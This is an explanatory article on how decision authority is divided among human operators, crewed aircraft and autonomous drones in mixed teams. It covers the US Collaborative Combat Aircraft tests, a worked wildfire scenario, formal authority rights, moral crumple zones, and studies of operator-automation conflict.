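# Shared authority in teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles with human operators

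## Crewed and uncrewed members of one team

In a mixed team, vehicles that carry people and vehicles that do not share a common task. Military writers usually call the practice manned-unmanned teaming. *Shield AI demonstrates multi-jet autonomy flights using Hivemind* (Airforce Technology, 2024) describes it as putting crewed and uncrewed aircraft, which used to operate separately, into the same combat unit. Once they share a task, somebody has to settle how authority is divided among the team's members. Authority is roughly a member's right to make a given decision or control a given resource.

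In October 2026 the pilot of a US Air Force F-22, a single-seat fighter, directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, while both were in flight. This was about the smallest mixed team possible. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave only high-level directives, which software aboard the drone turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. ExecutiveGov adds that the pilot commanded a single drone and did not fly it directly. It was the first time an F-22 pilot had controlled this type from the cockpit. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) calls the flight a key milestone because F-22s will be the first crewed jets to direct the Air Force's new drones.

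The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the drone flew, which combat tasks it simulated or whose software it ran, according to Airforce Technology. The software may have been Hivemind, made by Shield AI, a company that writes software for uncrewed aircraft. In November, Shield AI announced that Hivemind had carried out directives from an airborne F-22 pilot, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The timing fits the October flight, though the claim is the company's own. How the pilot gave the orders is still unclear. DonanımHaber's *ABD, yeni nesil havacılık paradigmasını test etti* reports that the pilot sent an updated mission plan over a tactical data link, which other sources have not confirmed, and notes that the full cockpit arrangement is not public.

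The flight is evidence that a pilot's short order can direct a manoeuvre by another aircraft, at least with one drone and a cooperative test range. It does not establish that the drone flew the manoeuvre the pilot intended. The announcement, as these outlets relay it, does not include how many orders the pilot gave or whether the pilot ever had to correct the drone.

F-22 pilots had earlier directed a different drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that often stands in for newer designs. In October 2025, a pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct one over the Nevada Test and Training Range. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes the new radios that both aircraft needed. For a second test in February 2026, engineers replaced the tablet with government autonomy software running on the F-22 itself and a new interface through which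 the pilot could send the drone on patrol or change its waypoints. They made the change because managing a tablet while flying a jet and working its weapons is really hard, as a General Atomics vice president had conceded, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

### The American programme

The YFQ-44A belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the Air Force's plan to buy uncrewed jets that fly with its fighters. The programme's first round also includes the YFQ-42A from General Atomics. The makers of both aircraft won production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force's secretary then spoke of buying more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Stassis reports a longer-range plan for 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and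 an eventual fleet of 1,000. The funding is less settled. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $996.5 million for procurement, but General Atomics says in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) that it is building aircraft with its own funds while the government's funding plans mature.

On 15 July the US Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, and a YFQ-42A did the same in November. On 26 October several of the programme's aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, all under Hivemind's control, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft flew or of which type, as UA.News noted in *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation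 for the first time*. Both types were due at the Emerald Flag exercise in December, but the Air Force has promised only "limited details" about it.

The only crash so far was on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A went down shortly after take-off, with no injuries. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the cause to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, changed the software and resumed flying. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this prototype. This is the manufacturer's account of its own product. If it is right, the crash has little to do with teamwork, because the fault lay in the software that keeps the jet flyable, a layer below the software that receives a pilot's commands.

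### Piloting, supervising, delegating

Shield AI (2026) distinguishes two layers of autonomy: platform autonomy, which keeps the aircraft stable and under control, and mission autonomy, which makes tactical choices such as where to go next and how to approach. Shield AI sells mission autonomy and has an interest in making it sound like a separate product, but the distinction is useful because a person can hand over either layer without the other.

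An asset is any vehicle or device that a team can send to do something, with or without people aboard. An operator is a person who directs or supervises an uncrewed asset. The operator may sit in a control room or, like the F-22 pilot in October, in another vehicle.

In remote piloting, the operator controls every turn, though software may hold the aircraft level. A fighter pilot who controlled a drone this way would be flying two jets at once, which Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* calls next to impossible, given what the pilot already has to do. In supervision, the asset follows a plan on its own while the operator watches and steps in when something looks wrong. In delegation, the operator sets a goal, usually with limits, and the software chooses how to achieve it. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's command for aircraft development,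 describes a demonstration of delegation in which two real drones running Hivemind flew in a partly simulated world. A virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead and told them to defend certain patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those areas, the drones had to respond without a flight path from the lead.

Supervision and delegation often occur together, and people confuse them. Delegation covers what the operator hands over beforehand, while supervision is what the operator does after that. A pilot can delegate a patrol and then watch it closely or not look again for ten minutes. The October flight certainly involved delegation, but nobody outside the test team knows how much supervision there was.

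A second pair of terms can apply to any of these arrangements. A machine with an operator in the loop waits for the operator's decision before it acts, while a machine with an operator on the loop acts unless the operator intervenes. *Skunk Works makes history*, in New Atlas, draws the same contrast and classes the 2025 tablet flight as on the loop, because the pilot could step in but did not approve each action.

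The practical difference is what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond, whether because they are busy, undecided or out of radio contact. With an operator in the loop, the machine waits for approval, whereas with an operator on the loop, it carries on unless told to stop. Neither default is safe in general, because a drone that waits for permission to swerve can hit a hill, and a missile launch that went ahead because nobody objected in time can't be undone.

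This is why one team, or even one aircraft, may need both arrangements at once. According to the US Air Force's release on the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator decides to release a weapon. Yet a general in charge of the programme says in the same release that the aircraft can autonomously run the sequence of steps for employing the weapon "within pilot-defined parameters". A human is therefore in the loop for the decision to shoot, while the aircraft may do much of the surrounding work without further approval. Tom's Hardware likewise treats tactical autonomy, safe flight control and weapons authorisation as separate functions, each with its own tests still to come.

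The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This is hard to reconcile with Shield AI's sales pitch, in which Hivemind keeps executing the commander's intent after the data link is lost. Perhaps both can be true if the operator keeps the right to command but temporarily has no way to use it. In that case, "at all times" describes a rule rather than what the operator can do.

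### How the members differ

Existing teams are mixed, which makes them harder to run than a team of identical drones would be. Their members differ in at least three ways that affect who should make decisions.

The obvious difference is that people aboard a crewed vehicle can die, so the team may accept risks for an empty aircraft that it would refuse for a crewed one. The Air Force calls its new drones "attritable", which SlashGear explains as cheap enough to risk in combat. A crew can also still use its own judgement if it loses radio contact with everyone else.

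Members also differ in what they can sense and do. The F-22 is older than the F-35 and has less advanced communications, and its crews keep radio emissions very low to stay hard to detect. According to FlightGlobal, this has made it difficult to exchange data even with other crewed aircraft. An F-22 pilot may therefore have more or less information about a drone's situation than the drone's software has, depending on the moment. The programme's two drones also differ from each other. In the live-fire tests, the YFQ-42A launched its missile from an internal bay and the YFQ-44A from under a wing. General Atomics claims that the internal bay improves stealth. If that is right, the same order could expose one drone to more danger than the other.

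To command a given member of the team, a crewed aircraft needs permission as well as the right radio. For the new drones, the F-22 comes first and the F-35 will follow, and FlightGlobal quotes an Air Force report that calls several other fighters "an emerging consideration". The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) describes a flight, made public in February 2026, in which a YFQ-44A switched in mid-air from one company's mission software to another's and completed test tasks with both. The Air Force wants this kind of interchange and has a common software architecture for it, described in its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Two programs given the order "defend this area" may carry it out differently, so it could matter a lot for a pilot to know which program the drone is running.

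Civil teams show the same differences. At sea, crewed survey ships map the seabed alongside uncrewed boats. On roads, robotaxis drive among human drivers and call on remote staff when they get stuck. In mines, autonomous haul trucks share roads with crewed graders and water carts.

### What ties them together

A coordination constraint is a requirement that links the actions of two or more team members. For example, the grader and the haul truck must not be on the same stretch of road at the same time. A constraint may concern order (survey first, then dig), timing (arrive within two minutes of each other) or distance (stay half a kilometre apart). Formation flight, as in the October test, imposes a distance constraint that the aircraft must satisfy continuously.

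The awkward property of such constraints is that no single member satisfies them. Write h for the position of a helicopter and s for that of a drone. A rule that keeps them 500 metres apart is

|h − s| ≥ 500 m

and it contains both positions. Each aircraft can respect its own speed limit, its own area and its own orders, and the inequality can still fail. So a check on each member by itself will not find the problem. Somebody or something has to look at the pair.

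Resilience, also a property of the whole team, is the ability to keep or regain safe coordination after a failure, an attack or a surprise. A team can lack it even if each vehicle is robust. For example, a drone that loses its data link may cope by flying on perfectly along its last planned route, but if the helicopter has meanwhile changed course into that route, the team is no longer safely coordinated.

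### A wildfire team

In a hypothetical case, a fire is moving up a ridge. A crewed helicopter carries water from a lake and drops it on a strip of ground ahead of the flames. Two uncrewed aircraft, Survey 1 and Survey 2, photograph the fire and the strip. A ground operator directs both from a truck. An incident commander runs the response from a command post and speaks to the pilot and the operator by radio.

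Two coordination constraints bind the team. Neither survey aircraft may come within 500 metres of the helicopter. And the helicopter may drop water only after a survey aircraft has photographed the strip, in pictures less than three minutes old, and the ground operator has found no firefighters in them. At the start, the team divides its decisions like this:

| Decision | Who takes it | Arrangement |
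|---|---|---|
| Which part of the fire to attack, and in what order | Incident commander | Orders by radio |
| The helicopter's path, the moment of the drop, and whether to refuse a drop as unsafe | Helicopter pilot | Flies by hand |
| Which area each survey aircraft covers, and when it comes home | Ground operator | Delegates the area |
| Route, speed and camera angle inside that area, and turning away from terrain or other aircraft | Software aboard each survey aircraft | Operator on the loop |
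| Whether a survey aircraft may enter the airspace above the strip | Ground operator | Operator in the loop: the aircraft waits outside |
| Whether the strip is clear of firefighters | Ground operator | Checks the photographs |

The helicopter also has a tablet that can send commands to Survey 1, but at the start the pilot has no right to use it for that and has to ask the ground operator.

Suppose the helicopter comes back from the lake early, while Survey 1 is halfway through its pass over the strip. The two aircraft are flying head-on, the helicopter at 40 metres per second and Survey 1 at 20. From 1,100 metres apart, they reach the 500-metre limit in (1,100 − 500) / (40 + 20) = 10 seconds, which leaves the operator very little time to notice, decide and type. The software can turn Survey 1 away, which keeps the distance but leaves the strip without a complete set of photographs, so the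 drop has to wait while the fire climbs. Or Survey 1 can finish its pass while the helicopter slows down or turns aside, if somebody tells the pilot in time. The commander wants the water dropped, the pilot wants clear air, and the operator wants the photographs. The table assigns each of them a decision, but it does not assign anyone the decision about which aircraft gives way.

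## What authority is, and who answers for its use

The wildfire team's table gives every decision one owner, but real teams often divide authority less neatly. Two people may both have the equipment to command one aircraft, and the software aboard may be able to reject commands from either of them. Asking who is "in charge" is then of limited use, because the answer depends on what each person is trying to control and who else wants to control it.

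*Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) builds this dependence into its definition of authority. One member always holds authority relative to one other member, and over one resource. A resource is anything a plan needs, which includes physical things such as a battery or a camera as well as tasks, goals and information. The helicopter pilot and the ground operator can look at the same photograph, but they can't both set Survey 1's route. The definition matters mainly for resources like the route, which are hard to share.

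A member's authority over such a resource consists of up to three rights:

- Access: the member may control the resource in order to reach a goal.
- Preemption: the member may take the resource from the other member as soon as they need it.
- Guarantee: once the member controls the resource, the other member cannot take it away.

Mercier and colleagues describe these as steps, each of which gives the member stronger authority. They also treat authority as divided between two members, so when one gains authority, the other loses it. For example, if the ground operator gains a guarantee over Survey 1's route, the pilot loses any right to preempt it.

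Since authority is relative to another member, someone has to settle it separately for each pair of members who might control the resource. With n members, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Survey 1's route has three possible controllers (the pilot through the tablet, the ground operator, and the software aboard), which makes three pairs. If the incident commander also got a tablet, there would be six pairs.

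### Waiting and seizing

Mercier and colleagues work through four combinations of rights for two members, X and Y, who want the same resource:

| X's strongest right | Y's strongest right | If Y is using the resource | If X is using the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Preemption | X cannot have it, now or later | Cannot happen |
| Access | Preemption | X waits | Y may take it at any time |
| Access | Access | X waits | Y waits |
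| Preemption | Preemption | X may take it at any time | Y may take it at any time |

The guarantee needs no column of its own. In all four combinations, a member with access has a guarantee exactly when the other member has no right to preempt. If P stands for the right to preempt and G for the guarantee, then

G(X) = not P(Y)

The picture of three steps is slightly misleading, because a member can have the third right, the guarantee, without the second, the right to preempt. Under mutual access, both members have a guarantee and neither may preempt. It is probably clearer to think of the guarantee as a limit on what the other member may do.

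Under mutual access, the second member to seek a resource waits until the first releases it. Mercier and colleagues call this cooperation. It works well as long as the first member finishes reasonably soon, but the rights themselves don't ensure that. With two resources, the members can deadlock, meaning that each waits permanently for the other. Suppose Survey 1 occupies the airspace above the strip and can leave only through the helicopter's approach lane, while the helicopter occupies the lane and can leave only through the airspace above the strip. Each has a guarantee over the space it occupies, so neither can leave.

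A gap in authority can also cause a deadlock. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, study automated transport vehicles that share a site with conveyors and manually operated machines. They distinguish deadlocks in which nobody has authority, authority is halfway through a transfer, or the members with authority are acting on incompatible understandings of the situation. The wildfire team never decided which aircraft gives way over the strip, so nobody has authority there. In that case, Markaj and colleagues recommend that the vehicles halt and refer the matter upwards. This works better for a warehouse cart than for an aircraft, which may have to keep moving to stay airborne.

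Mutual preemption has the opposite problem. Neither member ever has to wait, but Mercier and colleagues warn that the two can take the resource from each other indefinitely, which they call competition. Suppose the pilot sends Survey 1 north, out of the helicopter's way, and the operator, who still wants the photographs, sends it back south. If a new command arrives every five seconds and Survey 1 obeys each one, then at 20 metres per second it flies 100 metres north, 100 metres south, and so on (ignoring the time it takes to turn). After 20 seconds it is back where it started, and the helicopter has flown 800 metres towards it. If the two aircraft started 1,100 metres apart, they are now only 300 metres apart, well inside the 500-metre limit.

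When only one member may preempt, this can't happen. The member with the stronger right gets the resource and keeps it until they are done with it. But the other member may lose the resource halfway through a job.

### Two people who may command Survey 1

At the start, the pilot could command Survey 1 through the tablet but has no right to. The next table compares this arrangement with other ways of dividing authority over Survey 1's route. In each case, the helicopter returns early while the operator is directing Survey 1 over the strip.

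| Pilot's strongest right | Ground operator's strongest right | What can happen to Survey 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (as at the start) | Preemption | The pilot has to ask the operator by radio to move it |
| Access | Preemption | The pilot waits, and could lose it again after getting it |
| Access | Access | The pilot waits until the operator has finished the pass |
| Preemption | Preemption | The pilot sends it away, and the operator may send it straight back |
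| Preemption | Access | The pilot sends it away, and the operator waits to finish the photographs |

The first three rows have almost the same effect during the 10 seconds that matter, because the pilot cannot move Survey 1 without the operator's help. Access without preemption would help only when the operator isn't directing Survey 1, for example because Survey 2 has taken up all of their attention. A team that gave the pilot a tablet and a right of access might therefore wrongly think it had solved the problem.

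The software aboard is a third possible controller. Suppose the pilot may preempt the operator, the operator may preempt the software, and the software may preempt the pilot if the pilot's command would fly Survey 1 into a slope. Each pair has a clear order, but the three together form a circle, so if all three give different commands, each can be overruled by another. The definition allows this, and a table of two members cannot show it, so designers have to check the whole set of pairs as well as each pair.

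### Changing who has authority

The incident commander can't steer Survey 1, but could perhaps tell the operator to let the pilot direct it for the next five minutes. In doing so, the commander would exercise authority to change authority, which is the right to alter who holds which rights over a resource. A person can have this right without the right to use the resource, or the reverse. Mercier and colleagues use "meta-authority" for something closely related, the criteria that would justify a member's gain or loss of authority, which they left to future experiments.

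Designers can give a person and a machine different rights to change who has control. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars that was running around 2011, the driver could ordinarily move control towards the car or back again, while the car could only propose a change. The car could make the change itself in certain situations, such as an emergency in which the driver would react too late, but even then the driver could take control back.

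The order in which rights change may matter too. In an example from Mercier and colleagues, an operator has taken manual control of a robot and is driving it too close to an obstacle. The operator has the right to preempt the steering, while the robot has only the right of access. The software that manages authority first raises the robot's right to preemption, then lowers the operator's. According to their table, this takes the pair through mutual preemption, in which each can repeatedly seize the steering from the other. Reversing the steps would take them through mutual access instead, which avoids the seizing but makes the robot wait for the operator who is about to hit the obstacle. The order hardly matters if the intermediate state lasts a few milliseconds, but it could matter a lot if one of the steps needs a person to press a button.

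Somebody also has to decide who can change the allocation of authority, somebody has to decide who makes that decision, and so on upwards. In practice the chain usually ends outside the task, with the designers, employers and regulators who settled these questions beforehand. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this distinction in classifying 361 requirements for teams of people and robots, taken from 14 standards, reports and papers. One category covers who has authority while the team is working, and another covers the limits engineers build in on what the team can later decide. In the wildfire team, the choice of who directs Survey 1's search area falls in the first category, while a rule that no command from any tablet can switch off Survey 1's terrain avoidance would fall in the second.

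Mavridou and colleagues describe the human's power to override a robot as one of the built-in limits, but they list the requirements for override and shutdown under safety, so the two categories overlap somewhat. Several of the five experts they interviewed questioned the assumption that control flows mainly from human to robot, because a robot may sometimes have to guide a person or temporarily take over, for instance under time pressure.

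Mavridou and colleagues also tested their categories on a second collection, of 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Only four of these concerned override and shutdown, three starting or restarting the system, and one recovery from failure. They conclude that engineers specify too little about how a team behaves when normal operation breaks down. This seems plausible, but the shortage was much milder in the first collection, where the same three subjects made up 26 of 361 requirements (about 7%, against under 2% in the second). A count of requirements also doesn't show whether the systems have a working off switch, since one well-written requirement may be enough.

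### Ability, control and responsibility

Engineers who design shared control for cars and aircraft distinguish authority from ability, control, responsibility and autonomy. Ability is having what is needed, including time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility means having a duty to see to something before the event and being answerable for the outcome afterwards. Autonomy is how independently of others a team member acts. Mercier and colleagues preferred to work with authority rather than autonomy because they wanted a concept that covers both people and machines, and they took autonomy to concern only the machine.

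A person or machine can have autonomy or ability without authority. Survey 1's software has a good deal of autonomy inside its search area, but no authority to enter the airspace above the strip. The pilot has the ability to command Survey 1 through the tablet, but not the authority to do so.

For any one member, let B be the set of things they are able to do, A the things they are allowed to do, and R the things they answer for. A well-designed team should satisfy

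R ⊆ A ⊆ B

The formula means that members should be responsible only for what they are authorized to do, and authorized to do only what they are able to do. Control isn't in the formula because it describes what actually happens during an operation. A member should have control only if they have both the ability and the authority to exercise it, and whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility.

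A team can break this rule, for example, by giving the ground operator the authority to turn Survey 1 away from the helicopter when the operator may not be able to do so in 10 seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the usual principle that humans must have final authority over automation is right in some contexts and wrong in others, partly because human capabilities are limited.

Authority without control is another failure, and a lost radio link is the obvious cause. Mercier and colleagues mention a worse case, in which an autopilot disconnects itself without the crew realising, so nobody is flying the aircraft even though the crew has the authority and ability to do so.

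It can be sensible to withhold authority from someone who has the ability to act. The pilot may see the helicopter's path better than the operator does but not know where Survey 2 is. If the pilot used the tablet anyway, that would be control without authority, and it might either prevent a collision or cause one with Survey 2.

Designers sometimes accept a mismatch knowingly. The HAVEit engineers let the driver override the car even in emergencies the driver was too slow to handle, because liability law at the time required it. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate all of these concepts to "meaningful human control", roughly the demand that people keep real influence over what a machine does. They also add accountability to the list.

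### The moral crumple zone

The most unfair mismatch is responsibility without control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that automated systems tend to produce it. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash and so protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Her argument goes roughly like this:

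1. Designers, managers, software and operators share control over what an automated system does.
2. Operators get the part of the job that the automation can't do, often at short notice and with poor information, and people are bad at taking over in this way.
3. The press, the regulations and the rules for certifying equipment nevertheless focus on the operator.
4. So, after an accident, operators tend to bear more responsibility than their share of control would justify.

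The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 supports the first two premises. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Managers had known about the clogged filters that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. A presidential commission recognised these wider problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

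For the second premise, Elish also uses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At one point, two pilots were moving their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither knew what the other was doing. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they mostly monitored systems. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

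The third premise rests partly on regulation. Under a US federal rule, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Certifiers count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

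*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to military teams that harm civilians. In its account, an operator may understand the situation but still feel like a cog in the machine, or may fail to understand it because they had to decide too fast or had learned to trust a system that rarely needed them. Taking the blame for the harm can cause the operator lasting moral injury.

One objection is that the operators in these cases did make serious mistakes. Elish grants that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and that the operators at Three Mile Island made that accident worse. In her most recent case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software misclassified her. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, but the safety driver was looking down, and investigators asked whether she was streaming a television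 programme. Showing that such a driver bears too much blame requires some idea of how much would be right, which the argument lacks.

Elish also describes a case in which the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its maker rather than the operators. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, after technicians typed commands in a sequence that triggered a software error. She suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story came out, and partly because the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction. So blaming the operator is a tendency, probably strongest right after a public accident in which the operator seems to have had a chance to step in.

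Survey results conflict more directly with the fourth premise. In the three studies of *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave machine drivers substantial blame, often about as much as they gave human drivers in similar roles. Other results depend on the comparison. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

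Their own experiment suggests how both sides could be right. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to some harm, such as a loss of data. At first, 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed the system, the user and the victim. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates the shift, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. A person who types a request to a chatbot is in a different position from a trained drone operator, but the mechanism is plausible. People may be quite willing to blame a machine, and shift the blame to a nearby human only when blaming the machine is no longer an option.

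*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests judging an operator's fair share of responsibility by asking whether the role they had beforehand demanded too much or contained a conflict. For example, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) points out that an ambulance's crew may have to treat a patient while supervising the driving. Similarly, the wildfire team's ground operator has to search photographs for firefighters and also notice, within 10 seconds, that two aircraft are converging. If the aircraft collided while the operator was studying a photograph, most of the responsibility should probably go to whoever gave one person both jobs.

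### Where rules place final authority

The US rule for pilots in command gives one person both final authority and responsibility. Newer rules for uncrewed systems depart from this in different ways. Three of them are described below as they stood on the dates given, and their text and legal status may have changed since.

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It did not require an operator to approve every shot. It could allow a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once a person has activated it, usually after a review by senior officials. The Air Force has said that only a human operator decides to release a weapon from its new drones, which is stricter than the directive's general standard.

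The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Its negotiators settled on the principle that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be aboard but must have the means to intervene. This principle stays closest to the traditional model, since one person still answers for the ship. The organisation planned to adopt a voluntary code in 2026 and bring a mandatory version into force in 2032.

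In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule for drones flown beyond the operator's visual line of sight. It would shift much of the responsibility from an individual pilot to the company that runs the flights. The company would appoint an operations supervisor for the whole operation, and flight coordinators to watch over the flights and step in where they could.

Elish's argument implies that a rule holding one person responsible is risky if that person cannot intervene in time. A remote master with a slow data link, for example, could become a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Making the company responsible puts the burden closer to the people who choose the software and decide how many aircraft each employee watches, but a flight coordinator could still be blamed after a crash as the nearest human.

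Naming a final authority for each vehicle in a mixed team also leaves nobody with final authority over the distance between vehicles. The helicopter pilot has final authority only over the helicopter, and somebody else has it only over Survey 1.

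## How an operator and a machine come to disagree

Nobody in the wildfire team decides which aircraft gives way over the strip, so the ground operator and the software aboard Survey 1 can each do their job properly and still send the drone in opposite directions. This is an authority conflict, a state in which two members try to control the same resource (here Survey 1's route) for incompatible ends. *What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais) defines conflict by its effects. The two members' actions tend to take the system to different states, and the difference matters for the mission or for safety. Neither member needs to have made a mistake or to know about the conflict.

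Pizziol and colleagues distinguish conflicts over goals, resources and knowledge. In a conflict over knowledge, the operator may be wrong about what is happening now, what will happen next, or who is flying, and each error calls for a different remedy.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the helicopter leaves the lake early. Survey 1's software receives the helicopter's position directly by radio, while the operator's map is 20 seconds old and still shows the helicopter over the water. The software turns Survey 1 away from the strip. The operator sees no reason for the turn and sends Survey 1 back. The disagreement comes from different information, and an up-to-date map would end it.

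A better map doesn't resolve a conflict between goals. The operator may know exactly where the helicopter is and still want the last few photographs, because the drop can't go ahead without them, while the software gives the 500-metre distance priority over any photograph. Resource conflicts are similar, except that the goals are compatible. The team wants both the photographs and the water, but the airspace above the strip has room for only one aircraft at a time.

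Agreeing on goals before take-off helps less if the software can revise its own plans. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that people working with such software must track its changing priorities as well as the goals they originally set.

Two members with the same information and the same goals can still make different predictions. Suppose the aircraft are 1,100 metres apart and Survey 1, flying at 20 metres per second, needs 12 more seconds to finish its pass. The software assumes that the helicopter will keep flying at 40 metres per second, which would leave

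1,100 − (40 + 20) × 12 = 380 metres

between them, well inside the limit. The operator has watched this pilot all morning and expects them to slow to 20 metres per second before the drop. If the pilot does so immediately, the distance will be

1,100 − (20 + 20) × 12 = 620 metres

and Survey 1 can safely finish. No instrument can settle this, because the pilot hasn't slowed down yet. Somebody could ask the pilot, if there is time.

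The remaining disagreements arise when the operator doesn't know who is in control. Suppose the operator is steering Survey 1 by hand along the ridge when its terrain avoidance software takes over. The operator misses the small change on the screen that signals the takeover, assumes that the radio link is weak, and repeats the command, unknowingly working against the software.

### Disagreements that nobody has noticed

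The operator who wants the last photographs knows that the software has turned Survey 1 away, and can call the pilot, accept the turn or try to reverse it. People cannot respond in these ways to a disagreement they haven't noticed. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) describes how this happens in automated industry. Each party's intentions are scattered among the operators' knowledge, configuration files and control code, and nothing compares them while the system runs, so people discover a mismatch only through its consequences. The paper proposes a layer of software that would record the intentions of people and machines and flag conflicts before they cause a failure. One of its research questions is whether the layer can do this in time.

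Pizziol and colleagues describe a case from a July 2011 test of Ressac, an uncrewed helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The flight plan had three phases: fly to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma. During the first phase it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control using a switch whose position the software couldn't detect. While trying to land, the pilot accidentally flew over alpha. The software recorded the first phase as complete and moved on to the second, but the crew's procedure stayed at the first.

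At this point the crew and the software disagreed about where they were in the plan, but this made no difference while the safety pilot was flying. Then the rain stopped, the safety pilot switched the autopilot back on, and the helicopter set off for beta. The crew had expected it to head for alpha, so they thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic. The test wasn't meant to surprise anyone, but none of the people present, roughly a dozen or more, worked out what the helicopter was doing.

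To prevent this, Pizziol and colleagues suggest that designers either require the operator and the machine to make such a change together or have the machine tell the operator about it. They consider the second option less certain, because the operator can miss or misread the message.

### The Toulouse battery experiments

In an experiment Mercier and colleagues ran in Toulouse, a robot informed its operator in three places on the same screen, but most participants carried on regardless.

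Each of the 14 participants searched for a target with a real ground robot. Two later papers on the same set-up, *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) and *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012), describe the task in more detail. The participant sat in a closed room and saw the robot's surroundings only through its camera. The robot drove itself to the search area and looked for the target, a metal object with "OK" written on one side and "KO" on the other. The participant then took over with a joystick and had to bring the robot within 1.5 metres to read the words.

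While the participant was busy with this, an experimenter secretly triggered a low-battery signal. The robot switched to supervised mode and started back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator changed from "manual" to "supervised" and blinked twice, and the status line showed that the robot was returning to base. The participant could still take control by moving the joystick, but the robot headed for base again whenever they let go. Many participants kept taking control back, so it passed repeatedly between them and the robot.

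Ten of the 14 persisted with the target. Nine of these were still in conflict with the robot when the measurement stopped at 50 seconds. The tenth participant's conflict ended after 29 seconds, but that participant hadn't understood the reason either. The four who did understand took 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds.

An eye tracker recorded what they looked at. Seven of the ten who persisted had looked at one or two of the three signs, so a failure to look doesn't explain most of these cases. Two had looked at both the new mode and the return-to-base message. All four who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. Plausibly, they needed to see both what the robot was doing and why.

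Dehais and colleagues suggest that people persist because they find it hard to drop a goal they have committed to, and because the stress of a conflict narrows their attention. In the 2012 paper, participants who persisted spent 95% of their viewing time on the camera picture after the failure, compared with 82% for those who let the robot go. Those who let it go had also looked around the screen more before the failure, so some people may be less prone to this than others.

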